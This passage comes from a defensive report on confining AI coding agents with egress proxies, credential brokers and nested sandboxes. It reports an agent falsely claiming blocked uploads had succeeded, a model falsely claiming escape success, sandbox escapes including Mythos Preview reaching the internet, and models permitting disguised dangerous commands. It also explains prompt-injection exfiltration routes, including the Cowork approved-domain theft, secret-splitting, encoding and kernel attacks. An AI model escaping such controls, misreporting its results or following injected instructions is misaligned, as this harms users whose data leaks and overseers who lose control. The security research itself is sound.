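Suppose the developer's agent, to fix the bug, runs a command that downloads a code library from a public package registry. The operator first has to make sure that the request reaches the proxy. Many programs use a proxy only when a setting specifies one, and the agent can remove that setting. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls such settings "connectivity, not containment" and enforces the limit in the network instead. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up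 in which direct connections from the agent's user account fail and the proxy runs under the administrator's account, so the agent can't switch it off.

The proxy then identifies the request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can usually read only the server's name. To read more, it has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox would normally reject this as an attack, so the operator installs a certificate that makes them trust the proxy, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, checks the server, the path (the page or function requested) and the method (whether the request fetches, sends or deletes something), so it can distinguish a download from an upload to the same server.

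The next step is the policy check. In *Avalon-M1*, the policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests, and a final rule denies everything else. If the policy denies the download, the command gets an error. If the policy allows it, the proxy looks up the server's address and forwards the request. A safer proxy also checks the address. For example, the proxy built for testing coding agents in *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) rejects an allowed name that leads to an internal address.

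The proxy logs each request and the sandbox it came from. The *Avalon-M1* proxy can also log what a policy would block without blocking it, which helps operators find rules that would break ordinary work. Its operators can change a sandbox's policy, for instance from a broad one during set-up to a narrow one for the agent. The proxy then closes all connections opened under the old policy so that the agent can't keep using them.

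Some designs check network traffic twice. In *SNAS* (2026), a design from the data company Snowflake, the machine hosting the sandbox checks each packet's destination, labels the packet with a policy number, and sends it to a separate proxy. The proxy checks the packet again against a digitally signed policy, in case an attacker has taken over the host. Such an attacker could perhaps label packets with the number of a more permissive policy, unless the proxy also checks which policies that host may use.

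### Why the phishing exercise succeeded

Without an effective network limit, a malicious prompt can make an agent send out credentials. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, a prompt pasted by an employee led Claude Code to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for that prompt's success rate is about 80% to 99%.

Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check an instruction against what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, although some would probably have asked why a set-up step sent out credentials.

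Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files by default, so it might not have hidden the credentials. Its default network block would have stopped the transfer if the command had run inside the sandbox and nobody had approved an exception. However, the employee already trusted the prompt and might well have approved one. NVIDIA recommends company-wide blocks that individual users can't override and, where exceptions are possible, a separate approval for each connection.

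Keeping the cloud key out of the file would also have stopped this theft. A list of allowed domains would have stopped it only if the attacker's address wasn't on the list.

### Theft through an approved domain

An outside researcher showed that an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork by sending them through an allowed domain. The allowed domains included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to call the model. The attacker's file, placed in the user's shared folder, contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The instructions led the agent to read other files in the folder and upload them through the API with the attacker's key. The proxy let the files through because the API was an allowed destination.

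Anthropic had thought of the list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, but now describes it as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain lets the agent use every function the service offers, with any account the agent has a key for. If a developer allows her cloud drive's domain so that the agent can download a specification, she also allows uploads to a stranger's drive on the same service, unless something checks more than the domain.

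To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses on the agent's behalf. Anthropic checks requests inside the virtual machine because, on its servers, a Cowork request looks the same as any other customer's.

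Tying requests to a session's own identity blocks access to the attacker's account, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the user's account. The proxy's location may also be a weakness, since hostile code that gained root access in the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. Anthropic draws a wider lesson about custom software, because its hypervisors and system-call filters had been dependable and the part that failed was the proxy it wrote itself.

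### Blocking everything, checking destinations and checking contents

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compared several network policies on coding tasks in which the agent read material, such as project documentation, that contained an attacker's instructions. A guard checked each tool call before it ran, a sandbox blocked all network access and protected certain files, and a mediator outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent. Singh and Srinivasa counted harm from the resulting files and requests, without relying on the defences' own logs. The table shows the larger of their two main experiments.

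| Set-up | Attack runs that caused harm, of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 | 24 |
| Guard only | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator that checks destinations | 4 | 24 |
| The same, plus a check for copied secrets | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but every ordinary run that needed the network failed. Adding the mediator restored those runs but let secrets out in four attacks, as many as with the guard alone, because the mediator and the guard both checked only the destination of a request. The sandbox still prevented the two forbidden file changes that had got past the guard. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", where the payload is what a request carries.

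The check for copied secrets blocked any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file. In two runs of one task, the agent got past it by sending only the secret value. In a separate experiment, encoded secrets also got past the check. A stricter rule, which cut off the network and the shell once the agent had read a sensitive file, stopped every attack in that experiment but also blocked harmless uploads.

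A content check can instead allow only approved messages. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that accepted one public status message in four exact forms. It stopped both attacks, but it also rejected both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that the upload had succeeded, so an operator would need the proxy's log to see that it had been blocked. A more tolerant version stopped both attacks and accepted both harmless uploads. This approach works for a fixed status message, but not for the developer's replies to customers, which she can't write in advance.

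In these experiments, Singh and Srinivasa tested one model on tasks they wrote themselves, with two runs per task. The results are good evidence of how each check can fail, but weak evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

Attackers can also split a secret across several requests. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that hid instructions in web pages that an agent's software previewed automatically. In 480 runs with a small, older model, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successes. Splitting the data reduced the leakage measured in a single request by 73% and got past simple content filters. Lists of allowed domains, which block an attacker's server unless it is listed, were considerably more effective than changes to the prompt.

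Whether a message is harmful can also depend on who receives it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical details, which are appropriate for a health service but not for a restaurant booking. It proposes fixed rules for clear cases and a separate component that judges the rest in context. If that component is a language model, it could be open to prompt injection too.

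### The effect on ordinary work

How much useful work a network limit blocks depends heavily on the task. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched the built-in network limits of six coding agents on and off, using one model and two tasks that needed network access. Each run had several checks for useful work and for attack effects. With the limits on, the share of attack checks that succeeded fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, and the share of useful-work checks that passed fell from 90.9% to 66.4%. Almost all of the lost work depended on network access, and the agents did just as well on checks of code that ran locally.

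In one of these tasks, the agent had to install packages, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker. In Claude Code, the limit stopped the theft by blocking the package registry, which also kept the agent from finishing the installation. A policy that allowed the registry but blocked the attacker's server would probably have stopped only the theft. The result is therefore better evidence about blocking the network than about a well-chosen domain list.

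Davidovich and colleagues tested a list of 205 allowed domains, combined with limits on files and administrator rights. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The domain list alone made only one task impossible. For the others, agents could find equivalent files on allowed sites, although they often had to search for them or build tools from source, which took time.

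On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the fall came from removing administrator rights, which alone reduced success to 66.9%. The network list, file limits and further restrictions on privileges together lowered it by another 1.8 percentage points.

The full set of limits raised the average financial cost per task by between 16.0% and 167.3%, depending on the model and harness. Agents also kept retrying blocked connections, and runs with at least one refusal averaged 10.5. A long list of allowed domains seems to preserve most useful work, but the study didn't test its security, and each of the 205 domains gives the agent more functions that an attacker could misuse.

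### Routes that a domain list can miss

Before connecting to a website, a program looks up the site's address, and the name it looks up can carry data out of the sandbox even if the proxy would block the connection that follows. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. Those servers also need to refuse to look up names that the policy doesn't allow, or they could pass the data on.

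Network rules that list numeric addresses instead of names can become outdated because large services often change their addresses. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that such lists need regular updates or software that tracks the changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes address rules as insufficient and recommends rules based on names.

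A company may run a package mirror, an internal copy of a public registry, so that agents can install software without internet access. But the mirror usually has its own internet connection, and an attacker who takes control of the mirror can use that connection, as happened in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends blocking administrative functions that installers don't need, allowing the mirror to connect only to the registries it serves, and monitoring it for unusual traffic. Operators should protect the mirror as if it were directly exposed to the internet, since hostile code in the sandbox can reach it.

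Even a secure registry can provide something the agent isn't supposed to have. In the Go programming tasks that *Avalon-M1* describes, the public registry offered later versions of the project the agent was meant to repair, so the agent could download the fix. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sending download requests to chosen snapshots of a registry. A snapshot that predates the fix should prevent this, unless the fix is available elsewhere.

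Agents can also pass information to each other through shared services. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a model provider may offer file storage and web search through the same API as the model. One agent could leave data in a shared account for another, and a search would run on the provider's servers, outside the proxy's control. In their system, the program that forwards requests to the provider allows only requests to run the model by default.

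A proxy around the shell also won't control tools that run elsewhere. Errico and colleagues warn that network isolation gives little protection when an agent can use several MCP servers, because the agent can carry data from one to another. In the hostile bug report example, the drive and the mailbox could both be outside the shell's sandbox. Even a proxy that covered the mailbox would allow the connection to the developer's mail service unless it also checked the recipient and the attachment.

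### What a credential broker can prevent

A broker keeps the key to a service, such as a drive, outside the sandbox. The agent requests a file from the drive without the key. The broker checks which sandbox sent the request and whether that sandbox's policy allows the action. If the policy allows it, the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the file to the agent.

*Caging the Agents* puts the broker in a separate container next to the agent's. An audit of the same agents had found 12 API keys in a start-up file, where hostile code could read them. With the broker in place, the agent's container holds no raw keys. Houlamy and colleagues use the same method for the model provider's key, so the agent can't reuse it elsewhere.

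Cowork gives its virtual machine a limited session token and keeps the user's main credentials on the host. Hostile code could steal the token, but the token has narrower permissions and can be revoked without revoking the user's own credentials. A broker gives the code no key to steal, but the broker itself must be secure because it holds the keys for every service it supports. It should also reject keys supplied from inside the sandbox. Otherwise, an attacker could use their own account, as in the Cowork case.

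A hijacked agent can still misuse the broker's authority. In the hostile bug report example, the broker would add the developer's drive key to the request for confidential contracts and her mailbox key to the email that sends them out. The attacker would get the documents without having either key. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

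The developer can reduce this risk by having the broker allow only particular actions. A drive key that covers only the folder of customer specifications would help, since the agent couldn't fetch the contracts. A rule that lets the agent reply only to the person who wrote to it wouldn't help here, because the attacker wrote the email.

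## One sandbox inside another

An egress proxy depends on the kernel beneath it, so hostile code that takes control of that kernel may be able to change or bypass the proxy. A virtual machine can confine a kernel attack, but it forwards a stolen document like any other traffic. Putting a policy sandbox inside a virtual machine is an obvious response, and in July 2026 Red Hat, which sells software for running containers, published a test of this arrangement.

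### OpenShell inside Kata

The inner layer was OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that enforces a written policy on an agent. It combines Landlock, seccomp, an egress proxy, and a kernel setting that keeps programs from gaining extra privileges. The outer layer was a Kata microVM, in the version sold as OpenShift sandboxed containers. The arrangement matches NVIDIA's advice to run a sandbox inside a virtual machine.

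Red Hat set up three pods on one cluster. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, manages as a unit. All three used the same container image and the same coding agent, OpenCode, connected to the same service running the language model Gemma4-31b. Only the protection differed:

- Kata alone, with no filtering of network requests by destination;
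- OpenShell alone, in an ordinary runc container that shared the host's kernel;
- OpenShell inside Kata.

### The data theft

The first attack resembles the hostile bug report. A code change adds a harmless feature, but its description contains instructions for the agent to collect its environment variables, which can include API keys, and send them to an outside address as part of a routine review. Red Hat adapted the idea from Microsoft research published in June 2026, in which similar text in proposed code changes made automated build agents leak secrets.

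The testers assumed that the injection had worked and ran the resulting command directly in each pod, so no model read the text in this test. A separate pod acted as the attacker's server and logged everything it received.

With Kata alone, the listener received all the environment variables. In the two pods with OpenShell, the proxy refused the connection and the listener received nothing. The policy allowed only one destination, the service that ran the model.

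The listener makes the result more convincing because its log shows directly whether any data arrived, whereas an error message inside a pod would show only that the command had failed.

### The kernel flaw

When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in the page cache, an area of memory, so that it can serve the next request faster. Containers started from the same image on the same kernel share the image's read-only files, so they also share the cached copies.

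CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, is an error in the kernel's cryptographic interface. It lets an ordinary program overwrite the cached copy of a file it may only read, a few bytes at a time. The file on disk doesn't change. According to Red Hat, the attack works every time on any unpatched kernel since 2017. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

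The testers altered a harmless text file, whereas a real attacker would probably alter a library or program that another container was about to run. After each attempt, they started a fresh pod from the same image on the same machine, using an ordinary container, and read the file there. If the fresh pod had the altered text, the change had crossed from one container to another. They cleared the page cache between tests so one attack couldn't affect the next result.

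With OpenShell alone, the fresh pod had the altered text, even though every OpenShell protection was on. The attack opened a file it was allowed to read, used no network connection and needed no extra rights, so the policy had nothing to block. Red Hat labels this result "HOST COMPROMISED", which somewhat overstates what the test showed. The attack changed what other containers on the machine would read, but the testers didn't take control of the host.

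The attack failed in both pods with Kata, and the file was unchanged inside each pod and in the fresh pod. Kata supplied the pod's files through virtiofs, a system for sharing files between a host and a virtual machine, and the attack could not overwrite the cached copy there.

| Protection | Data theft | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kata alone | Data reached the listener | File unchanged in both pods |
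| OpenShell alone | Proxy blocked it | Altered file appeared in the fresh pod |
| OpenShell inside Kata | Proxy blocked it | File unchanged in both pods |

Red Hat argues that if an attacker took over the guest kernel, any damage would stay in the virtual machine. The design should achieve that, but the test doesn't confirm it, because the attack failed inside Kata before getting that far.

An updated kernel would also have stopped this attack without a virtual machine, as would a system-call filter that blocked the faulty interface. Red Hat rejects such a filter, saying it would break encryption software, but reports no test of what would stop working. A virtual machine's separate kernel is most valuable against flaws that nobody has found yet, and the flaw used in this attack had been in Linux for nine years.

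### How far three pods can settle the question

A full comparison would include a fourth arm, a pod with neither protection. Its absence matters less than usual because each attack succeeded in one of the single-layer pods, so both would almost certainly have succeeded in an unprotected pod.

The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. Red Hat had argued in an earlier article that OpenShell stops data theft but not kernel attacks, and that Kata does the reverse. It then tested one attack of each kind. The results confirm the argument for these two examples, but two attacks are far too few to estimate how many OpenShell and Kata together would stop.

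The article doesn't report how often the testers repeated each attack. Repetition would probably have added little information, because the network rule was fixed and the kernel attack doesn't depend on lucky timing.

Red Hat rightly says that scripting the theft tests OpenShell more strongly than using a model would, but it doesn't estimate how often OpenCode would have obeyed the hidden instructions.

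The test also didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job. Under a policy that allowed only the model service, the developer's agent couldn't read the customer's email or download a library to fix the customer's bug. A looser policy would let the agent do more work but give an attacker more approved destinations to misuse, as happened with Claude Cowork. Although the article's title mentions benchmark data, the article contains no figures for speed, memory or cost.

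Red Hat sells the outer layer and offers a joint AI product with NVIDIA, so it had a commercial interest in showing that customers need both layers. But it published its configuration files, scripts and attack code, so others can check the results. The explanation of why each layer failed also fits how containers and virtual machines work. The individual results are therefore believable, but there are too few to support a general claim about nested sandboxes.

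### Complementary and redundant layers

A second layer can provide complementary protection, by stopping attacks the first cannot stop, or redundant protection, by stopping attacks the first should have stopped but didn't. The test shows only complementary protection.

In the combined pod, Kata did not help prevent the theft, nor did OpenShell help prevent the kernel attack. The chance that the theft succeeds is therefore the chance that the proxy fails. If the developer mistyped a rule in the proxy's policy and allowed the attacker's address, the theft would succeed with or without Kata.

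Red Hat tested the attacks in the top two rows of the next table. The other two rows follow from how the layers work.

| Attack | Can OpenShell stop it? | Can Kata stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an unlisted address | Yes | No |
| Using a kernel flaw to reach other containers | No | Yes |
| Opening a host file that nobody shared with the pod | Yes | Yes |
| Emailing a document through a permitted mailbox | No | No |

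Testing for redundancy would require attacks like the one on the unshared host file. An experimenter would introduce a fault into one layer, such as an overly broad file rule, and check whether the other layer still blocked the attacks. She would then repair the fault and repeat the test with the layers swapped.

The email attack, which is the hostile bug report again, shows the limit of combining products by the gaps they fill.

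An attacker might also use a kernel flaw to steal secrets. In the nested pod, OpenShell's proxy apparently ran inside the microVM, on the same guest kernel as the agent's code. Red Hat warns that a kernel flaw could let an attacker corrupt a security tool that shares a kernel with the code it is meant to control. If such a flaw worked inside the guest, the attacker could disable the network policy and send the secrets out, and Kata would forward them, although the virtual machine would still protect the host.

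Copy Fail couldn't have done this in the test, because it didn't work inside Kata, but another flaw might. Running the proxy outside the microVM would help if all traffic had to pass through it. To carry out the theft, the attacker would then have to escape the microVM or find a flaw in the proxy.

### When one cause defeats both layers

People often justify a second layer by multiplying failure rates. Suppose that two layers are each able to stop a certain kind of attack, and that each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in

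0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1% of attacks. The second layer has cut successful attacks to a tenth.

Now suppose that in 5% of attacks, a single cause defeats both layers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so its failure rate q in the remaining 95% of attacks must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which gives q ≈ 0.053. If the layers are independent apart from the common cause, both fail in

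0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3% of attacks. This is more than five times the 1% that multiplication predicts, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

More layers of the same kind would hardly help. If a third layer also failed 10% of the time and had the same common cause, all three would fail in about 5.01% of attacks. If the common cause occurred half as often, in 2.5% of attacks, two layers would both fail in only about 3.1%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a designer should look for shared weaknesses before adding another boundary.

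The most obvious weakness that nested sandboxes can share is a kernel. The pod with OpenShell alone had container namespaces, Landlock, a seccomp filter and a block on extra rights. All four depended on the host's kernel, and Copy Fail got past all of them at once. A container inside another container would have the same problem.

Two layers can also have the same weakness without sharing any code. The guard and the network mediator that Singh and Srinivasa tested both checked only a request's destination, so the second check added no protection against a secret sent to an approved address.

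Shared folders are another common cause, because hostile code doesn't have to break either boundary to read a folder that both layers share. In a similar case, Cowork on the Mac gave its virtual machine access to the whole disk, so one guest-kernel flaw was enough to expose files that both boundaries were supposed to protect.

Trusted software outside the sandboxes can also defeat both. A second sandbox that also shared the project folder with the developer's editor wouldn't have stopped the Pillar escapes in which the editor ran a file from that folder.

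The people who run the system can also cause both layers to fail. An administrator who neglects updates may leave both out of date. A user who approves every prompt may grant the same exception in the inner layer and then in the outer one.

### A policy gate backed by a sandbox

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) comes closer to measuring redundancy. Jing tested a system in which one component proposes an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, another component runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. No component can both propose and approve an action. An operating-system sandbox then limits what an approved action can do. A harmful action has to get past both the gate and the sandbox, whose jobs partly overlap, although the gate isn't itself a sandbox.

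The benchmark has 313 cases, including 122 dangerous commands disguised to get past the rules, for example by writing a protected file's location in an unusual way. Five of the 122 couldn't run on any system, which leaves 117 for the main comparison.

| Set-up | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No gate and no sandbox | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks command text | 51 | 43.6% |
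| Full gate | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The bottom two rows differ only in the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the gate. Supporting a claim about redundancy requires this kind of figure, a count of the attacks that the second layer stops after the first has failed.

However, the 7.7% comes from predictions. Instead of running all 117 attacks, Jing used a set of rules to work out what the sandbox would do in each case, and counted an attack as successful if the system would permit it. Requests for human approval also counted as permitted, on the cautious assumption that an agent might find a way to approve its own request.

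Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, on a copy of the system.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or shell refused the command | 57 |
| The sandbox refused because nobody was available to approve | 4 |
| The agent itself refused | 5 |
| The command couldn't run in the copied system | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| The command ran and had an effect | 5 |

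The measured success rate uses only the 66 commands that the sandbox refused or that had an effect. Five of these had an effect, a rate of 7.6% with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 17%. Its closeness to the predicted 7.7% is a coincidence, because the rules predicted only 3.0% for the same 66 commands. Across all 94 commands, the rules predicted five effective attacks, none of which was among the five that had an effect. The predictions matched the real outcomes in 89.4% of cases only because most commands were predicted to have no effect and had none.

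Three of the five effective commands deleted files inside the agent's workspace, where the sandbox allowed changes. The result of a fourth was unclear because the agent had created extra files. The fifth escaped the sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the workspace. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace, but it blocked deletion only on the disk volume that held the workspace, and the decoy was on another volume. The rules relied on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deletion, and a benchmark based only on predictions would have missed this gap.

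The best evidence for the sandbox comes from running the same commands with it on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs (51.1%), the command was blocked with the sandbox on and ran with it off. No command was blocked only with the sandbox off. The "off" setting also removed the approval step, so the 51.1% reflects the combined effect of the sandbox and the approval step. In a first attempt at the unprotected runs, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file, then repeated the runs with stricter exclusions.

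The main comparison didn't test the sandbox without the gate, so it can't show how much the gate would add to a sandbox. The study was also run by one person, who tested his own system on a single Windows computer. The 45 changed pairs are still solid evidence that this sandbox stopped many real commands, but the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% is better treated as an estimate.

### Mismatched layers

Two layers can block useful work when their rules disagree. The gate refused none of the benchmark's 54 ordinary tasks. Adding the sandbox raised the predicted refusals to six (11.1%), after correcting an initial count of 11 that included five tasks where reading a file had been mistaken for writing to it. The main cause was that the gate allowed changes in a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the working folder.

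The handover from one layer to the next can also fail. At first, Jing's gate approved a description of the action without checking the exact file that would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. In two of seven tests of such changes, the system deleted a decoy file. After the gate was fixed to compare the file's contents at approval with its contents before running, none of the seven ran. On the benchmark's 31 attacks of this general kind, adding the second check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it made no difference to the disguised commands.

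If an inner sandbox approves a network request by its hostname and the outer sandbox forwards it by its IP address, both must check the same destination. Otherwise, an attack can get through even when each sandbox follows its own rules correctly.

Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for either layer. Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then gave them 59 disguised attacks, each five times. Going by the majority of the five answers, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These figures overstate the failures, because a model that asked for confirmation was counted as permitting the attack. But the models often answered the same case inconsistently, even at the setting meant to minimise variation, so an operator couldn't rely on a model that had refused once to refuse again.

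### Official advice on isolation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. It warned that an agent might discover and exploit weaknesses in its sandbox. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency encouraged organisations to use several layers of isolation and to check their configurations regularly. The checks are as important as the layers, since a shared folder or an outdated component can defeat several layers at once.

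The NCSC also set out a scale for isolating the computer that runs an agent, from no isolation, where the agent runs beside other work, to dedicated hardware. A microVM with a container inside would fall between the two, because it has its own kernel but still shares the host's processor and the software that runs virtual machines. Dedicated hardware removes the risk that comes from sharing these, but it doesn't stop a stolen document from leaving through a permitted connection.

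A separate scale for network access has four levels, from no restrictions to no external access with a model hosted locally. The policy in the Red Hat test was close to the strictest level. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. The developer's agent could then use the libraries it needs without internet access. However, she would have to know beforehand which ones to include, and someone else would have to bring in the customer's email.

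Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, separate the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. If the proxy and the logs run on a different machine from the agent, a flaw in the agent's kernel no longer gives an attacker direct access to them. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to stop an agent immediately by cutting its network access and connection to the model. That control should be outside every sandbox the agent might escape from, or an attacker who gets through both layers may be able to disable it.

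## How often AI models leave a weak sandbox

The NCSC warns that an agent might exploit weaknesses in its sandbox. This risk depends on a model's ability to escape when told to and its inclination to leave when it finds a way out during ordinary work. The two need different tests, because a model may be able to escape but rarely try, or try often and fail.

An escape also requires a weakness. Let W mean that a sandbox has a usable weakness, T that the agent tries to use it, and E that the agent escapes. Then

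P(E) = P(W) × P(T | W) × P(E | T, W).

To measure ability, a tester plants a weakness and tells the model to escape. If the model cooperates, the first two factors are close to 1, so the result reflects the third. To measure inclination, a tester gives the model a task other than escaping and plants a weakness that is easy to use, which brings the third factor close to 1. Neither test estimates P(W), which depends on how well operators configure and update their sandboxes.

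### Escaping on request

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure models' ability to escape containers. The benchmark, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, has 18 tasks, each a container with a planted weakness that was already publicly known. Eight weaknesses are in the container's settings or runtime, such as excessive rights or an exposed connection to Docker. Six involve the host's kernel or the separation it provides, and four involve Kubernetes.

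The model gets a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights. The researchers tell it to escape, but not which weakness is present. To succeed, it must return a secret text from a file outside the container. This file is in the virtual machine that runs the container, so a model that succeeds is still confined. Checking for the exact text guards against false claims of success. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 86.7% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for such claims.

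The first round covered nine models, with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in a share of 0.50 of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.49. A security expert had rated the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 5. The published rates for Opus 4.5 correspond to these counts:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time an expert would need | Successful runs by Opus 4.5 |
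|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 |
| All | 18 | | 44 of 90 |

None of the nine models solved a task at the two hardest levels. The perfect score on the easiest tasks is more worrying for most operators, because those tasks contain ordinary configuration mistakes. The developer would make one of these mistakes if she connected her agent's container to Docker so that the agent could build software.

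When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 improved only when its token limit was low. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a company's sandbox could perhaps use a prompt injection to tell an agent about it.

The scores can reflect a model's willingness to escape as well as its ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also gave up before using all its tokens in 92.3% of its failures, and about 46% of its runs contained wording that resembled a refusal. Reluctance may therefore explain some of the gap. Because a differently worded prompt might remove that reluctance, a low score is weak evidence that a sandbox would contain the model.

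### The update with Claude Mythos Preview

Within two months of the first publication, the researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five runs. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

The newer models also had a limit of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. In the first round, average success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Opus 4.5 kept working until its tokens ran out, so it might have solved more tasks with a larger budget. The comparison with Mythos Preview therefore reflects both a better model and a longer attempt.

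Marchand and colleagues also give two figures for Opus 4.5, 49% in the first results and 56% in the comparison with Mythos Preview, without explaining the difference. The first is probably the share of runs that succeeded (44 of 90), and the second the share of tasks solved at least once (10 of 18). Those ten tasks would be the six easy ones and four of the seven at level 3.

If so, the 56% should be compared with Mythos Preview's 100%. For single runs, the comparison is 49% against Mythos Preview's 84%, since Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a model that solves a task in 30% of single runs would solve it at least once in five independent runs about 83% of the time. An operator should use the repeated-run figure if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-run figure if one failed attempt would raise an alarm. Retrying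 is cheap, since many runs in the first round cost about one dollar.

In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox by breaking its own environment during an attack. Crashes also accounted for 65% of Opus 4.6's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more.

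That rule is sensible for measuring theft, though it may understate what the models could do with a sturdier target. It also omits the damage from crashes. Of 75 crashes in the longer runs, 18 disabled the whole virtual machine. On a shared server, such a crash could stop everyone else's work even if the agent stole nothing.

### What the planted weaknesses leave out

SandboxEscapeBench contains no correctly configured, fully updated containers, so its success rates don't measure the chance of escaping a typical container. It also doesn't include previously unknown flaws. The newest numbered flaw in the set dates from 2024, and AISI notes that every successful breakout in the first round used a weakness that was already public. The study did not cover escapes from the outer virtual machine, and nobody monitored the agents or tried to stop them.

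Anthropic has reported one escape outside the benchmark. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted sandbox, reached the internet and contacted a researcher. The article describes the internet access as unauthorised, but also says that the model was told to try to escape. According to Futurism, those instructions came from a simulated user, and the model was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The escape is therefore evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence of what it would do during ordinary work.

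### Leaving without being asked

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test, run at Anthropic, of how inclined models are to leave a sandbox. The test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside. It has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The sandboxes range from light process isolation to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration mistake or publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so that the result depends on whether the model chooses to use it.

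The tasks are ordinary system administration, and some are impossible to finish inside the sandbox. The bait is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. Other text adds temptation with instructions to search thoroughly or statements that the work is important or urgent, but it never permits the model to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write these texts, and AI judges removed any that were unrealistic or permitted leaving. Everything runs inside a second, hardened sandbox.

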